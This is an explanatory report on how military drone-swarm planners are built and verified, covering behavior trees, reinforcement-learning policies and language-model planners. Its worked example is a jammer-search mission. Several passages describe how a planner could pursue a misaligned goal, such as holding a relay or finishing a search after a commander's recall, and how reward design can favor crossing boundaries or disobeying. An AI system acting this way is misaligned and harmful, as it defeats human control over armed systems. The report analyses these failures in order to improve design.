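# Scripted, learned and language-model planners for military drone groups: verification and misaligned goals

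## What the planner of a drone group decides

A military drone group, often called a swarm, is a set of uncrewed aircraft that carry out one mission together and share information by radio. Armed forces use or plan to use such groups to search ground, relay communications, distract air defenses and strike targets. Each drone runs software that keeps it in the air. The group also needs a planner, which is software that turns the mission into tasks, assigns each task to a drone, and revises the tasks when a drone fails or the situation changes. Engineers can write the planner by hand as rules, train it by trial and error in simulation, or build it on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their choice affects how much anyone can establish about the group's behavior before launch.

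In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, Robert Tollast describes current technology as one operator with many platforms and finds no use of true swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. Swarmer, a Ukrainian-US software company, has deployed early swarm technology in combat since April 2024, according to its US chief executive, Alex Fink, in Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*. Claims in Chinese state media go further. In January 2026, state television showed a test in which one soldier could control more than 200 drones while algorithms allocated tasks and switched drones between reconnaissance, diversion and strike, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2026). In another state media report, cited in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), engineers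 at a Chinese state electronics company say that their 96-drone swarm can finish a mission with no signal.

### Layers of drone autonomy

The software of a drone group is organized in layers. At the bottom, flight control keeps each aircraft level, holds its speed and height, and corrects for wind many times a second. The next layer handles the behavior of a single drone, such as flying a route, searching one patch of ground, or landing. The planner works above these, at the mission level, and decides for the whole group which drones search and which one relays radio traffic, in what order they cover the ground, and when to give up.

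*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but more finely divided hierarchy for spacecraft. An operator states an intent, and a mission planner chooses the tasks that would satisfy it. Further layers turn the tasks into routes, the routes into waypoints, and the waypoints into thrust commands. Measurements pass back up the hierarchy so that the planner can report whether the mission is still feasible. The paper describes the mission planner as "traditionally human", though software may take over the job.

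*OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)* (Chung, 2021) is a briefing on a program at the U.S. research agency DARPA for teams of up to 250 robots in city fighting. It calls the mission the "game" and a tactic a "play", which draws on lower layers called "behaviors" and "skills". One play, "Surveil Area", takes a polygon on the map, the drones to send, and a concluding action. Even if the code for that play is flawless, the planner, whether a person or a machine, still has to choose the play, draw the polygon and pick the drones.

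The U.S. Air Force makes a related division between flight autonomy and mission autonomy in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft safe in the air. Mission autonomy is "essentially the pilot in the seat", according to an officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. The magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* describes how, on February 24, 2026, one of these jets changed from one company's mission software to another's without landing. This software is not a full group planner, because a pilot in a crewed fighter still gives the drones their basic directions. But separating flight software from mission software has the same consequences for a group planner. Vendors can update the mission software without rechecking the aircraft's flight safety, but sound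 flight software gives no assurance about the mission, since a drone can fly safely to the wrong place.

### Authority that belonged to a leader

In a foot patrol, the leader decides who searches, who stays on the hill with the radio, and when everyone turns back. In a drone group, a planner can make these choices, and its users can set how much it decides. An older essay in War on the Rocks says a commander can write a detailed plan and let the swarm adapt it, or set only a task, such as finding enemy targets, and leave the method to the software. Swarmer's product is closer to the second option. Defense One (2025) reported that regular soldiers could use it to outline basic mission parameters while the drones work out the rest. Fink wants humans to decide which targets are valid, but a planner that chooses where to look still determines which targets an operator sees.

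Some designs let the group add to its own task list. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a search and rescue design for uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs) in which the mission operator sets some tasks and the swarm generates others from what it discovers in flight. The swarm allocates tasks by auction without a central coordinator, so the planning is spread across the group. A single constant in the allocation rule keeps the operator's tasks ahead of the self-generated ones. Group behavior can also emerge without anyone planning it. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2020) pointed out that robots in a swarm interact, and that the resulting collective behavior affects how humans can command them.

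*Whose Decision Was It?* (Burak Oktenli, Lieber Institute, 2026) examines how a drone group's decision rule affects accountability. In some groups, every drone must meet its own targeting threshold before the group attacks. Other operations succeed when enough drones get through, and in others the followers rely on one lead drone. Engineers and commanders fix this rule at design time, which also determines where human judgment enters, if anywhere. If the design did not require a human decision, an investigator cannot later find one.

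Current U.S. policy fits such decisions poorly. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) applies the directive to a hard case. A brigade sends a swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one. A human leader would decide or radio for permission, but a planner will do whatever its design leads it to do, even if nobody considered scattered tanks when building it.

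### Three kinds of planner

A scripted planner follows rules that people wrote. One common form is a state machine, in which a drone is always in one named state, such as searching or returning, and defined events move it to another. According to Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Swarming* (2025), designers can define the states and triggers exactly, as high-risk moments in a mission require, and can still allow some randomness, for example in a search pattern. Another form is the behavior tree, a tree of conditions and actions that the software re-evaluates from the root many times during a mission. With either form, an engineer can trace a decision back to the rule that produced it, though this takes time in a large program.

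A learned policy is a neural network, essentially a long formula with many adjustable numbers, that maps what a drone or a commander program observes to an action. It learns its behavior through training instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in a simulator, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the score. Hobbs and colleagues say this takes thousands to millions of simulations. The finished network is often small, with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes, so it runs easily on an onboard computer.

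With a language-model planner, the commander gives an order in ordinary language, and a large language model turns it into tasks for the drones or a whole plan. This suits officers who have no time to program. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports that the Pentagon is seeking this kind of plain-language command through its orchestrator contest. Because the model has learned from a vast body of human writing, it can handle orders that its programmers didn't foresee, but it may also carry over unrequested habits from that writing.

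Real systems mix these kinds. In *Low-Altitude Agentic Networks* (2026), large language models on the ground or on nearby computers interpret the mission, a smaller model or deterministic code on the drone handles routine decisions, and deterministic controllers and specialized models fly the drone. *LAEI* (Park, Jung and Kim, 2026) nearly reverses this arrangement. Each drone flies on a learned policy, while a mothership assigns destinations by fixed procedures. The mothership swaps the destinations of any two drones if the swap shortens their total distance to travel by more than a small margin. When a drone drops out, the mothership spreads new goals over the area and reassigns the remaining drones.

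In a flat simulated world with five drones and eight obstacles, this version finished in 84 steps, against 100 for learned policies without supervision. Park and colleagues also measured the mothership's contributions separately and found smaller gains. One swap shortened the total distance by 0.78%, and the recovery step raised coverage after a loss from 83.1% to 85.8%. LAEI uses a scripted planner on top of learned flying. A seller could truthfully call it an AI swarm, so a buyer would need to ask which layer the network runs to find out what kind of planner it has.

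### The search mission

A small invented mission makes the differences easier to see. An enemy jammer, a transmitter that drowns out radio signals, stands somewhere in a square 3 km on each side. Six drones launch from a point just inside the southern edge. The square divides into 36 cells of 500 m by 500 m, and the commander's order has five requirements:

1. Search the cells until a drone finds the jammer, and report its position.
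2. Keep one drone in place as a radio relay between the searchers and the launch point.
3. Keep every drone inside the boundary.
4. Turn a drone back when its battery falls to 20%.
5. Bring every drone home when the commander orders a recall.

A lieutenant could work with this order, but a programmer needs more detail. The relay's battery will also fall to 20%, so requirements 2 and 4 conflict unless another drone takes over first. Someone must decide whether a thirty-second gap counts as a violation. The jammer may block the recall signal, so someone must also decide whether a drone that has heard nothing for five minutes should assume a recall or keep searching. If one distant cell remains when every battery is at 24%, the planner has to choose between finishing the search and bringing the drones home with charge to spare.

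### Specification, verification, testing and reward

A specification settles such points by stating exactly what the system must always, never or eventually do. A drone with its battery at or below 20% must always have returning as its only task. A drone must never be outside the square. Together, the drones must eventually visit every cell, unless one of them finds the jammer or a recall comes first.

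Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. A proof covers every case in a mathematical model of the system, but it may not hold where the model differs from reality. If the model leaves out wind, the proof does not rule out a gust pushing a drone over the line. Testing means running the system on chosen cases and checking what happens. Hobbs and colleagues recommend starting with simple simulation, then moving to detailed simulation, the real flight processor, real sensors and actuators, moving robots in a laboratory, and finally flight. At each stage, they want the software's decisions to affect what happens next in the test, because replaying recorded data cannot show the consequences of a bad decision.

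Tests cover only the cases someone tried. Suppose a tester of the search mission tracks only which of 36 cells each drone is in and its battery level, divided into 100 steps. One drone then has 3,600 possible conditions, and six drones have 3,600⁶, or about 2 × 10²¹, possible combinations. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 70 million years. Many of those combinations never occur or make no difference, which is partly why proof is possible.

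A reward function resembles a specification, but its purpose is to score behavior during training. The training algorithm adjusts the learned policy to increase that score. Park and colleagues add up four weighted terms for each drone: progress toward its goal, arrival, a penalty for collisions, and a bonus for keeping a safe distance. Because the terms are summed, a gain on one can offset a loss on another. Suppose a trainer gives one point for each newly searched cell and deducts three for crossing the boundary. A shortcut outside the square that gains four cells then earns a net point, and training will reinforce it, although the specification counts the same flight as a failure. A heavier penalty would stop training from reinforcing that shortcut, but it would not guarantee that the drones meet the specification, since the network learned from simulated situations and will encounter others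 in the field.

### Deterministic, predictable, verifiable

Arguments about drone software often confuse determinism, predictability and verifiability. A system is deterministic if the same inputs always give the same outputs. It is predictable if a person who knows it can tell in advance roughly what it will do. It is verifiable if someone can show in practice that it meets its specification. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, notes in a glossary that people sometimes use "deterministic" for conventional software in contrast to machine learning, although a frozen learned model may be deterministic too. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) explains that a model that has stopped learning is a fixed function, so the same input always produces the same output.

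A fixed network can still be very hard to predict. Hobbs and colleagues call trained controllers typically static and deterministic, but they also list unpredictable behavior in novel situations among the problems of such controllers. Both descriptions can hold because determinism only guarantees that a learned policy will choose the same action when the positions, battery levels and wind are the same, and identical inputs hardly ever recur. If one drone is 40 meters from its earlier position, determinism implies nothing about what the policy will do.

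A neural network that is hard to predict can still be verified. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recounts how researchers proved exact safety properties of a neural network for ACAS Xu, an airborne collision-avoidance system. It judges the method unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons, because the computation required can explode as the network grows. A scripted planner can also be unpredictable but verifiable. If a rule picks the next search cell at random from the 36 on the list, nobody can predict the choice, and the same inputs may produce a different one, but it is easy to prove that the rule never picks a cell outside the boundary.

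Language-model planners are also often non-deterministic. They commonly produce text by sampling (weighted random choice), so the same model can give different answers to identical inputs. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), this conflicts directly with aviation certification, which relies on repeatable tests. Designers can switch sampling off, but small differences may remain in both language models and learned policies. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) attributes some non-determinism to parallel hardware, because computers round numbers as they calculate and the order of operations can therefore change the result.

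### Two questions about planners

A planner that is hard to verify might break down and leave drones circling until their batteries run low. It might also work well toward a misaligned goal, which is an outcome the system steers toward across varied circumstances although the people responsible for it did not intend that outcome. For example, a planner might come to prioritize unbroken radio contact over both the search and the recall. It could then skillfully reassign and reroute drones, and hold the relay in place after the commander called everyone home.

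Military competition may favor the kinds of planner that are hardest to verify. In June 2026 the Air Force put six vendors in a contract pool for its mission autonomy software. It will pay the full licensing fee only for combat capability that matches what its operators need, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. These terms give a vendor a financial reason to offer a planner that is hard to verify if it performs better in exercises than one whose behavior an engineer can prove.

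## Behavior trees and other scripted mission logic

The two common forms of scripted planner are the state machine and the behavior tree. State machines came first, and game programmers developed behavior trees because large state machines had become hard to change. The two forms pass control between rules differently, so they also differ in how much an engineer has to rework to add a rule.

### How a behavior tree runs

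A behavior tree has a root at the top, branching nodes below it, and leaves at the ends. The root sends out a signal called a tick at a set rate, and a node runs only when a tick reaches it. As Colledanchise and Ögren explain in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), the node then immediately returns one of three values to its parent, the node above it: success if it has achieved its goal, running if its work is under way, and failure otherwise.

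The leaves are conditions and actions. A condition tests whether something is true, such as whether the battery is at or below 20%, and returns success or failure. An action, such as flying to a point, returns running while the drone is on its way, success when it arrives, and failure if it can't get there.

The branching nodes determine which leaves receive a tick. A sequence ticks its children from left to right until one returns failure or running, then passes that value up. A selector, also called a fallback, stops at the first child that returns success or running, so it works as a list of options in order of priority. Parallel nodes tick all their children, and decorators modify a single child, for instance by cutting it off after ten seconds.

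Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, put these rules into set notation. A state is everything the tree can read at one moment, such as positions, battery levels and messages. Subtree 1 returns success in the set of states S₁ and failure in the set F₁, and subtree 2 has the corresponding sets S₂ and F₂. A sequence of the two succeeds on S₁ ∩ S₂ and fails on F₁ ∪ (S₁ ∩ F₂). A selector succeeds on S₁ ∪ (F₁ ∩ S₂) and fails on F₁ ∩ F₂. The formulas hold at every level of the tree, so an engineer can start at the leaves and calculate which states lead to which action.

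Many trees also have a blackboard, which *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) defines as the tree's shared memory. One node can write a fact there, such as a target's position, and another can read it later.

An ordinary sequence or selector starts again from its first child at every tick, but some trees contain nodes with memory, which resume at the child that was running. This avoids repeating finished work, but it also skips any safety checks among the earlier children. Serbinowska and colleagues found a drone tree in which resuming at a remembered child prevented the tree from detecting a critically low battery. Software libraries use different names for the two versions, so an engineer who copies a diagram from one library to another can change the drone's behavior without noticing.

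### A tree for the search mission

In the search mission, each of the six drones can run its own copy of one tree. The drones keep a common blackboard up to date by radio. It lists which cells are free, claimed or finished, and which drone holds the relay post. The root is a selector with six children, in this order:

1. If the drone is within 50 m of the boundary, turn inward.
2. If a recall has arrived, fly home.
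3. If the battery is at or below 20%, release any claimed cell or relay post, then fly home.
4. If the relay post is empty or this drone already holds it, claim it and stay there.
5. If nobody has found the jammer and a cell is free or already this drone's, claim that cell and search it, reporting the jammer if the sensor detects it.
6. Fly home.

Each of the first five lines is a sequence that begins with a condition. Line 6 is a single action that a drone carries out when nothing else applies.

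On a normal tick, drone 4 is halfway through a cell in the middle of the square with 63% of its battery left. The root ticks line 1. The boundary is far away, so the condition fails, the sequence fails with it, and the selector moves on. Line 2 fails because no recall has arrived, line 3 because the battery is well above 20%, and line 4 because drone 1 holds the relay post. In line 5 the condition succeeds, since the jammer has not been found and drone 4 has a cell, and the search action returns running. The sequence passes running to the root, and the tick ends without reaching line 6.

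Minutes later, the battery reading slips from 20.1% to 19.9%. On the next tick, lines 1 and 2 fail as before, but the condition in line 3 now succeeds. The first action marks the cell as free on the blackboard and returns success. The second starts the flight home and returns running, so the selector stops there and line 5 receives no tick. *A Toolchain to Design, Execute, and Monitor Robots Behaviors* (2021) states that a running action aborts when ticks stop reaching it. Another drone can claim the unfinished cell. The order of the lines already implies the switch from searching to returning, so it needs no separate rule.

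In *Behavior Trees for UAV Mission Management*, Klöckner (2013) notes that a basic tree stops a task abruptly, without signaling it first. If a drone aborts a camera mission because of a fault, its cameras may stay on and drain the battery, which is a problem if the charge is already low. He added entry and exit steps to each task so that the software can switch such equipment off.

### Why transitions multiply in a state machine

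A state machine for the same drone would have four states: turning inward, returning, relaying and searching. Each state can lead to the other three, so there are 12 possible transitions. In general, N states have N(N − 1) possible transitions, or 2,450 for 50 states. A designer may not need all of them, but a drone that must react to a low battery at any moment needs a transition from every other state to returning.

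Ögren and Sprague trace the problem to state machines storing transitions inside the states. The code for one state therefore has to refer to others, whereas a subtree in a behavior tree only has to return whether it succeeded. Colledanchise and Ögren compare a transition to the "goto" statement of early programming languages, which sent a program to another line with no automatic way back. A tick resembles a function call, which returns to where it was called when the work is done.

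Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, counted the nodes and connections they had to add to each when extending the program of a robot that fetches and places an object. A rule to recharge whenever the battery ran low took eight changes in both. Two other additions, tucking in the arm and docking at the end, took fewer changes in the state machine than in the tree. However, some additions take more changes as a state machine grows. By their formula, adding a state that the robot must be able to enter from anywhere takes four changes plus one for each existing working state. With 50 working states, the recharge rule would take 54 changes in the state machine and still eight in the tree. Reordering priorities is also simpler in a tree, where an engineer moves a branch, than in a state machine, where the same edit affects every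 state.

State machines keep some advantages over behavior trees. Iovino and colleagues point out that an operator who knows a state machine's current state can see every possible next step, while a tree can switch from almost any action to another at the next tick, so operators need more training to use trees. Ögren and Sprague report that state machines and trees with internal variables have equal expressive power, and compare the choice between them to choosing a programming language.

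### From computer games to combat drones

Behavior trees came from games because game characters had many behaviors to manage well before robots did. Grasping and navigation are research fields in robotics but trivial in a virtual world. Isla's *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI* (2005) describes characters with about 50 behaviors. His team mostly arranged them in prioritized lists. At each tick, the first behavior on the list that could run did so, interrupting any lower one already running. Fixed priorities soon needed exceptions. For example, a character should normally fight rather than climb into a nearby vehicle, but it should climb in if the player is already inside. The programmers handled this with a separate trigger placed above both behaviors.

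In *Increasing Modularity of UAV Control Systems using Computer Game Behavior Trees* (2012), Ögren, a researcher at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, drew a behavior tree for a combat drone. The drone's first priority is to avoid the ground, and its second is to evade missiles. If enemies are in range, it fights when the odds are acceptable and otherwise disengages. If its fuel is just enough to get home with the required margin, it flies home. It carries on with its patrol, strike or surveillance task only when none of this applies. Ögren argued that new low-priority branches cannot disturb collision avoidance, because the tick always reaches the avoidance branch first.

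Military simulations also use behavior trees. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) shows one in which an aircraft intercepts another, matching the target's speed and altitude while a separate branch handles steering. *BVR Gym* (2024), a training environment for air combat beyond visual range, uses a hand-written tree to fly a simulated F-16.

### OFFSET and the RISE system

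DARPA's OFFSET program tested scripted mission logic with real vehicles on training ranges. Northrop Grumman, one of its two main contractors, built the Rapid Integration Swarming Ecosystem (RISE), which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Seiwert and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. RISE uses the program's hierarchy of mission, tactics, primitives and algorithms. A primitive directs one robot, for example to move to a point while avoiding threats, and an algorithm reads sensors or drives motors.

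An operator draws a gesture on a map to call up a tactic, and draws a line between two tactics to put them in order. By default, a tactic starts only when every tactic leading into it has succeeded, and fails if any of them fails. The operator can change this with logic gates. An OR gate needs only one success, and a NOT gate turns a failure into a success, so a backup tactic can start when the main one fails.

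RISE assigns tasks by bidding. When a tactic starts, a central program called PyC2 breaks it into jobs and announces them by radio. Each robot replies with a bid based on its distance from the job, its battery, its condition and a few other factors. PyC2 compares the bids and sends out the assignments. Taranta and colleagues chose a central bidding system because it made clear which robots would take a task and reduced radio traffic. This design also creates a single point of failure, since nobody can command the swarm if PyC2 stops or loses contact. The jammer in the search mission could cut that contact. In one field experiment, another company, Heron Systems, replaced the central bidding with distributed auctions so that robots could take on tasks even when they could be reached only through other robots.

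The final experiment took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, Tennessee, in a mock town of about 45 buildings. In one mission chain, a timer sent three fixed-wing drones to scan the whole area. A minute later, a second timer started three quadcopter scans, and after another minute, a third timer sent ground vehicles north along routes the operator had drawn. By the end of the event, one operator controlled 174 vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

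The operator worked with a commander, an engineer who monitored the vehicles' condition, a field operations officer, and eight or nine support staff. The vehicles mainly gathered information, because positioning and sensor errors kept the ground robots from entering buildings reliably. Some vehicles sat idle when hardware failed or the automation was inadequate. The experiment therefore showed that scripted logic can divide a large reconnaissance task among many vehicles, but it was a much weaker test of whether such logic can carry out an assault.

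RISE's tactic chains are scripted logic, but they are not strictly behavior trees. A chain advances as tactics finish, without re-evaluating everything from a root at each tick, and a tactic can have several parents. The primitives run as state machines. Taranta and colleagues observe that robotics has been moving toward behavior trees but say their system did not support them.

The other main contractor, Raytheon BBN, built a system called CCAST with the same division into tactics, primitives and algorithms. Its operators pointed and clicked in virtual reality, whereas RISE users drew gestures. CCAST sent messages through fixed access points, while RISE's radios passed them directly from vehicle to vehicle. According to the Northrop Grumman team, two neighboring CCAST robots could lose contact if either lost its connection to its access point, which raised the risk of collision. The two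 contractors together fielded more than 300 vehicles in the final experiment, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021).

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more indirect, because companies that field drone groups seldom publish their mission logic. Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan say in *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution* that current systems often rely on rigid behaviors. They flew three drones with language-model agents and still concluded that such systems need deterministic safety logic. Serbinowska and colleagues write that behavior trees have replaced hand-written state machines across robotics, and have run their own trees on underwater vehicles and quadcopters. These examples all come from research vehicles, so they show that engineers still choose scripts, but not how many armed forces use them.

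### Unforeseen situations and clashing rules

Whoever writes a behavior tree has to know the field and anticipate what the drone may meet. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) makes this point about wargaming software. The search mission's tree covers a recall that arrives but not one that the jammer blocks, so a drone that has heard nothing for ten minutes keeps searching, as written. At Fort Campbell, the digital map left out the trees in the town, so the operator had to draw no-go zones around them by hand before the aircraft could plan safe routes.

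Basic trees and state machines also only react to current conditions. Klöckner notes that neither plans ahead for what the drone will need later. In the search mission, a drone with 21% of its battery left may set off for the farthest cell, more than 3 km away, and turn back before it arrives. An author can add a rule that compares the charge needed for the trip with the charge remaining, but must first anticipate the problem.

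Rules that work separately can conflict. Suppose the launch point lies 30 m inside the southern edge. A drone with a low battery flies home under line 3 until it is 50 m from that edge, where line 1 turns it inward. Once it is farther away, line 1 returns failure and line 3 sends it home again. The drone goes back and forth until its battery runs out. The error is visible in the set notation, because line 3 takes control only in states where lines 1 and 2 both fail, and no state at the launch point is among them. Moving line 3 to the top would let the drone land, but would also remove the boundary check for every drone with a low battery. A better repair is to exempt a strip around the launch point from the boundary check.

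Game programmers call this kind of flipping "dithering." Iovino and colleagues show a robot that dithers because two conditions are in the wrong order. It drives to the delivery point before it has picked up the object, then sets off to fetch it. As soon as it leaves, the condition of being at the delivery point fails, so it drives back and repeats the cycle endlessly.

Branches can also depend on one another less visibly, through variables they share on the blackboard, and Iovino and colleagues discourage shared variables because of this dependence. If an engineer deletes the step in line 3 that releases the relay post, line 4 will treat the post as occupied after the drone holding it has flown home, and no other drone will replace it. Six lines form 15 pairs that could clash in such ways, and 50 lines form 1,225.

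### How fast people can rewrite a script

Defenders of scripts can reply that people can read the rules and change them quickly. During the final OFFSET experiment, the Northrop Grumman team decided that aircraft with low batteries should gather at a recovery point instead of landing at the nearest clear spot. Engineers changed the landing tactic and tested it in simulation within two hours, then used it the same day on more than 70 aircraft. Taranta and colleagues say PyC2 cut the time to develop a tactic from weeks to hours.

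This is a strong reply when a problem recurs from one flight to the next and engineers are on hand. It is weaker when a problem first appears mid-flight, especially under jamming, because the drones may have to finish on the rules they took off with. A quick edit can also introduce a new conflict. For example, an instruction to gather at a recovery point near the edge of the search area would cause the same back-and-forth with line 1, and a simulation would reveal it only if someone tried a recovery point there.

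## Group policies learned by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder for a drone group than for a single drone, because each drone's best action depends on what the others do, and the others' policies change while it learns.

### The Markov game

Researchers usually describe this problem as a partially observable Markov game. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the actions taken. "Partially observable" means that no drone can observe the whole state.

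In the search mission, the state includes every drone's position and battery level, the list of searched cells and the jammer's location. Each drone receives only an observation, such as its own position and battery level and the radio messages it has received. It chooses an action, such as claiming a cell. The simulator combines all six actions, adds randomness for wind or lost messages, and computes the next state. The reward function then gives each drone a number.

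A policy assigns a probability to each action for a given observation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected discounted return:

V = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the next, and so on. E is the average over the game's randomness, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.995, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away for less than 1%. A trained policy therefore tends to favor early gains and give little weight to distant losses.

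### Local actors and a critic with full information

The number of joint choices grows quickly with the size of the group. If each aircraft has three tactics, three aircraft have 27 possible combinations and ten have 59,049. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) give all aircraft of one type the same policy, which makes training easier because each aircraft's experience improves the policy they share.

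Experience can still go out of date when drones share a policy. If drone 1 learns to search far away because drone 2 usually holds the relay post, what it learned no longer applies once drone 2's behavior changes. The standard remedy is centralized training with decentralized execution, which uses two kinds of neural network. The actor is the policy and receives only the drone's local observations. The critic estimates the expected return and receives the full state during training.

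Suppose drone 3 searches an empty cell while drone 5 finds the jammer, and the whole group earns a reward. The critic's input showed drone 5 close to the jammer, so the critic's estimate of the reward was already high. The training algorithm calculates the difference between the outcome and that estimate, called the advantage. The difference is small, so drone 3 gets little credit for searching the empty cell. The algorithm makes an action more likely in similar situations when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

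In flight, each drone runs its own actor without the critic, so the group can keep working when jamming cuts it off from a central computer. But the software may contain no group plan for an engineer to inspect. Any coordination comes from behavior that the actors learned together in training.

Combat training also needs opponents. In self-play, a policy fights a copy of itself, so the opposition improves as the policy does. But the policy may learn to beat only its current copy and lose the ability to beat older ones, so training can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. League play reduces this risk by drawing opponents from a pool of policies with different strategies.

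### A learned commander for air combat

A system from Switzerland combines these methods. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, come from an AI institute in Lugano and armasuisse, the Swiss defense procurement agency. In their simulator, teams of F-16 fighters and slower A-4 attack jets fight at close range with cannon. Low-level policies steer the aircraft, and a commander policy decides which of three low-level policies each aircraft uses:

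- **Engage** moves the aircraft behind an enemy. At each step it earns up to 0.05 points for good posture, which is the square root of a product of four numbers between 0 and 1. Two of these measure the angles between the aircraft, one the roll and one the distance. Because the numbers are multiplied, one bad value ruins the score.
- **Attack** tries to destroy the enemy. A kill earns 1 to 10 points, with the most for a shot from directly behind, and a looser posture score adds up to 0.05 per step.
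- **Defend** earns points for increasing the distance to the enemy, measured as a fraction of the map's size.

All three lose 5 points if the aircraft crashes, leaves the map or is shot down by the enemy, and 0.1 points for each shot they take.

The low-level policies trained in duels at four levels of difficulty. At the first level the opponent flew to random points, and at the second it pursued the learner. At the third the learner fought itself, and at the fourth it faced a random mix of third-level policies. In duels between the third- and fourth-level versions of the F-16 attack policy, the fourth-level version won 64%, lost 15% and drew the rest.

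The team then froze these policies and trained a commander for each aircraft type in 3-against-3 fights. The commander's actor receives data on the aircraft it is directing, the two closest opponents and the nearest friendly aircraft. Each choice lasts at most 15 low-level steps. Training each commander took up to 30 hours on a 32-core computer. The training algorithm limits how much a policy can change in one update, so a single lucky fight cannot overturn it. At the team's setting, the algorithm's objective is highest when an action with a positive advantage becomes 25% more likely.

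Selmonaj and colleagues ran 1,000 fights for each team size. They compared the commander system with a single network that received the full state and steered the aircraft directly.

| Fight | Learned commander: win / draw / loss | Single network: win / draw / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 90% / 3% / 7% | 0% / 2% / 98% |
| 5 against 5 | 87% / 4% / 9% | 0% / 5% / 95% |
| 10 against 10 | 83% / 6% / 11% | 0% / 6% / 94% |

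The commander had trained only in 3-against-3 fights, so its results with larger teams are a success for shared policies. Its high win rates are less impressive because the opponents chose their tactics at random with fixed odds, attacking 70% of the time whatever the situation. Beating random selection among similar skills is much easier than beating an enemy who plans. The single network also didn't get the staged training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having a commander.

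Splitting the decision in two makes the system easier to inspect, because an engineer can log each of the commander's choices by name. In 3-against-3 fights, the commander chose attack 76% of the time, engage 20% and defend 4%. Selmonaj and colleagues left it to later work to determine which distances and angles lead to each choice.

### What the commander's reward trades off

The commander's own reward has only two parts. A kill earns 1 to 5 points, given by 2 cos ω + 3, where ω is the angle of attack. A shot from directly behind (0°) earns 5 points, one from the side (90°) earns 3, and one at the worst angle (180°) earns 1. A crash, a departure from the map or a loss to enemy fire subtracts 5 points.

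Suppose an attack can end only in a kill, worth k points, or in the loss of the attacker, which subtracts 5, while staying out of the fight earns nothing. If the probability of a kill is p, attacking has a positive expected reward when pk is greater than 5(1 − p), or when p exceeds 5/(5 + k). The aircraft therefore needs more than a 50% chance of a kill from directly behind, 62.5% from the side and 83% at the worst angle. The formula sets these same thresholds for every mission, but a human commander might accept worse odds to protect a city, or refuse good odds with the last aircraft available.

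Discounting shifts the balance further toward attack. If an aircraft makes a 3-point kill now and is lost 200 decisions later, the loss subtracts only about 1.8 points, so the return is still positive, at about 1.2.

The reward does not account for fuel, civilian aircraft or the purpose of the fight. Each aircraft also receives its own reward, so losing a wingman does not directly reduce that reward. The commander's observations do not include a recall order, so the policy cannot respond to one. Even if they did, turning for home would earn no reward, and if home lay beyond the edge of the map, crossing that edge would carry the same penalty as being destroyed. These omissions are minor in a study of dogfighting tactics but would be serious if someone reused the commander as a mission planner.

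### A reward for the search mission

A trainer could try to turn the five requirements of the search mission into a score that all six drones share:

- +1 for each cell that the group searches for the first time
- +20 when a drone reports the jammer's position
- −0.05 for each second that the relay post is empty
- −10 each time a drone crosses the boundary
- −0.1 for each second that a drone at or below 20% battery does anything except fly home
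- −0.1 for each second that a drone does anything except fly home after a recall

The drones have to share one score because one of them serves as the relay. If each drone earned points only for the cells it searched, the relay drone would earn nothing, and training would push all six to search. Assuming a cell takes two minutes to search, an extra searcher adds 1 point to the shared score in that time, while leaving the relay post empty subtracts 6. Training therefore favors keeping a relay in place.

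The recall is much harder to express in the reward. If a drone is halfway through an ordinary cell when the order arrives, finishing the cell takes a minute, incurs a 6-point penalty and earns 1 point, so the drone does better by obeying. But if only one cell remains and the group hasn't found the jammer, the jammer must be in that cell, and searching it incurs a 12-point penalty and earns 21 points. The reward therefore favors disobedience when the planner is closest to finishing its search, even though the commander may have ordered the recall because enemy fighters are approaching.

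A penalty of 1 point per second would fix this example, since the drone would then lose 120 points for taking two more minutes. The trainer would still have to decide when the clock starts. If it starts when the drone receives the order, a drone outside radio range loses no points, and training slightly favors routes with poor reception. If it starts when the commander sends the order, a drone loses points even if it never received the order, and the policy may learn to stay close to the relay or go home early.

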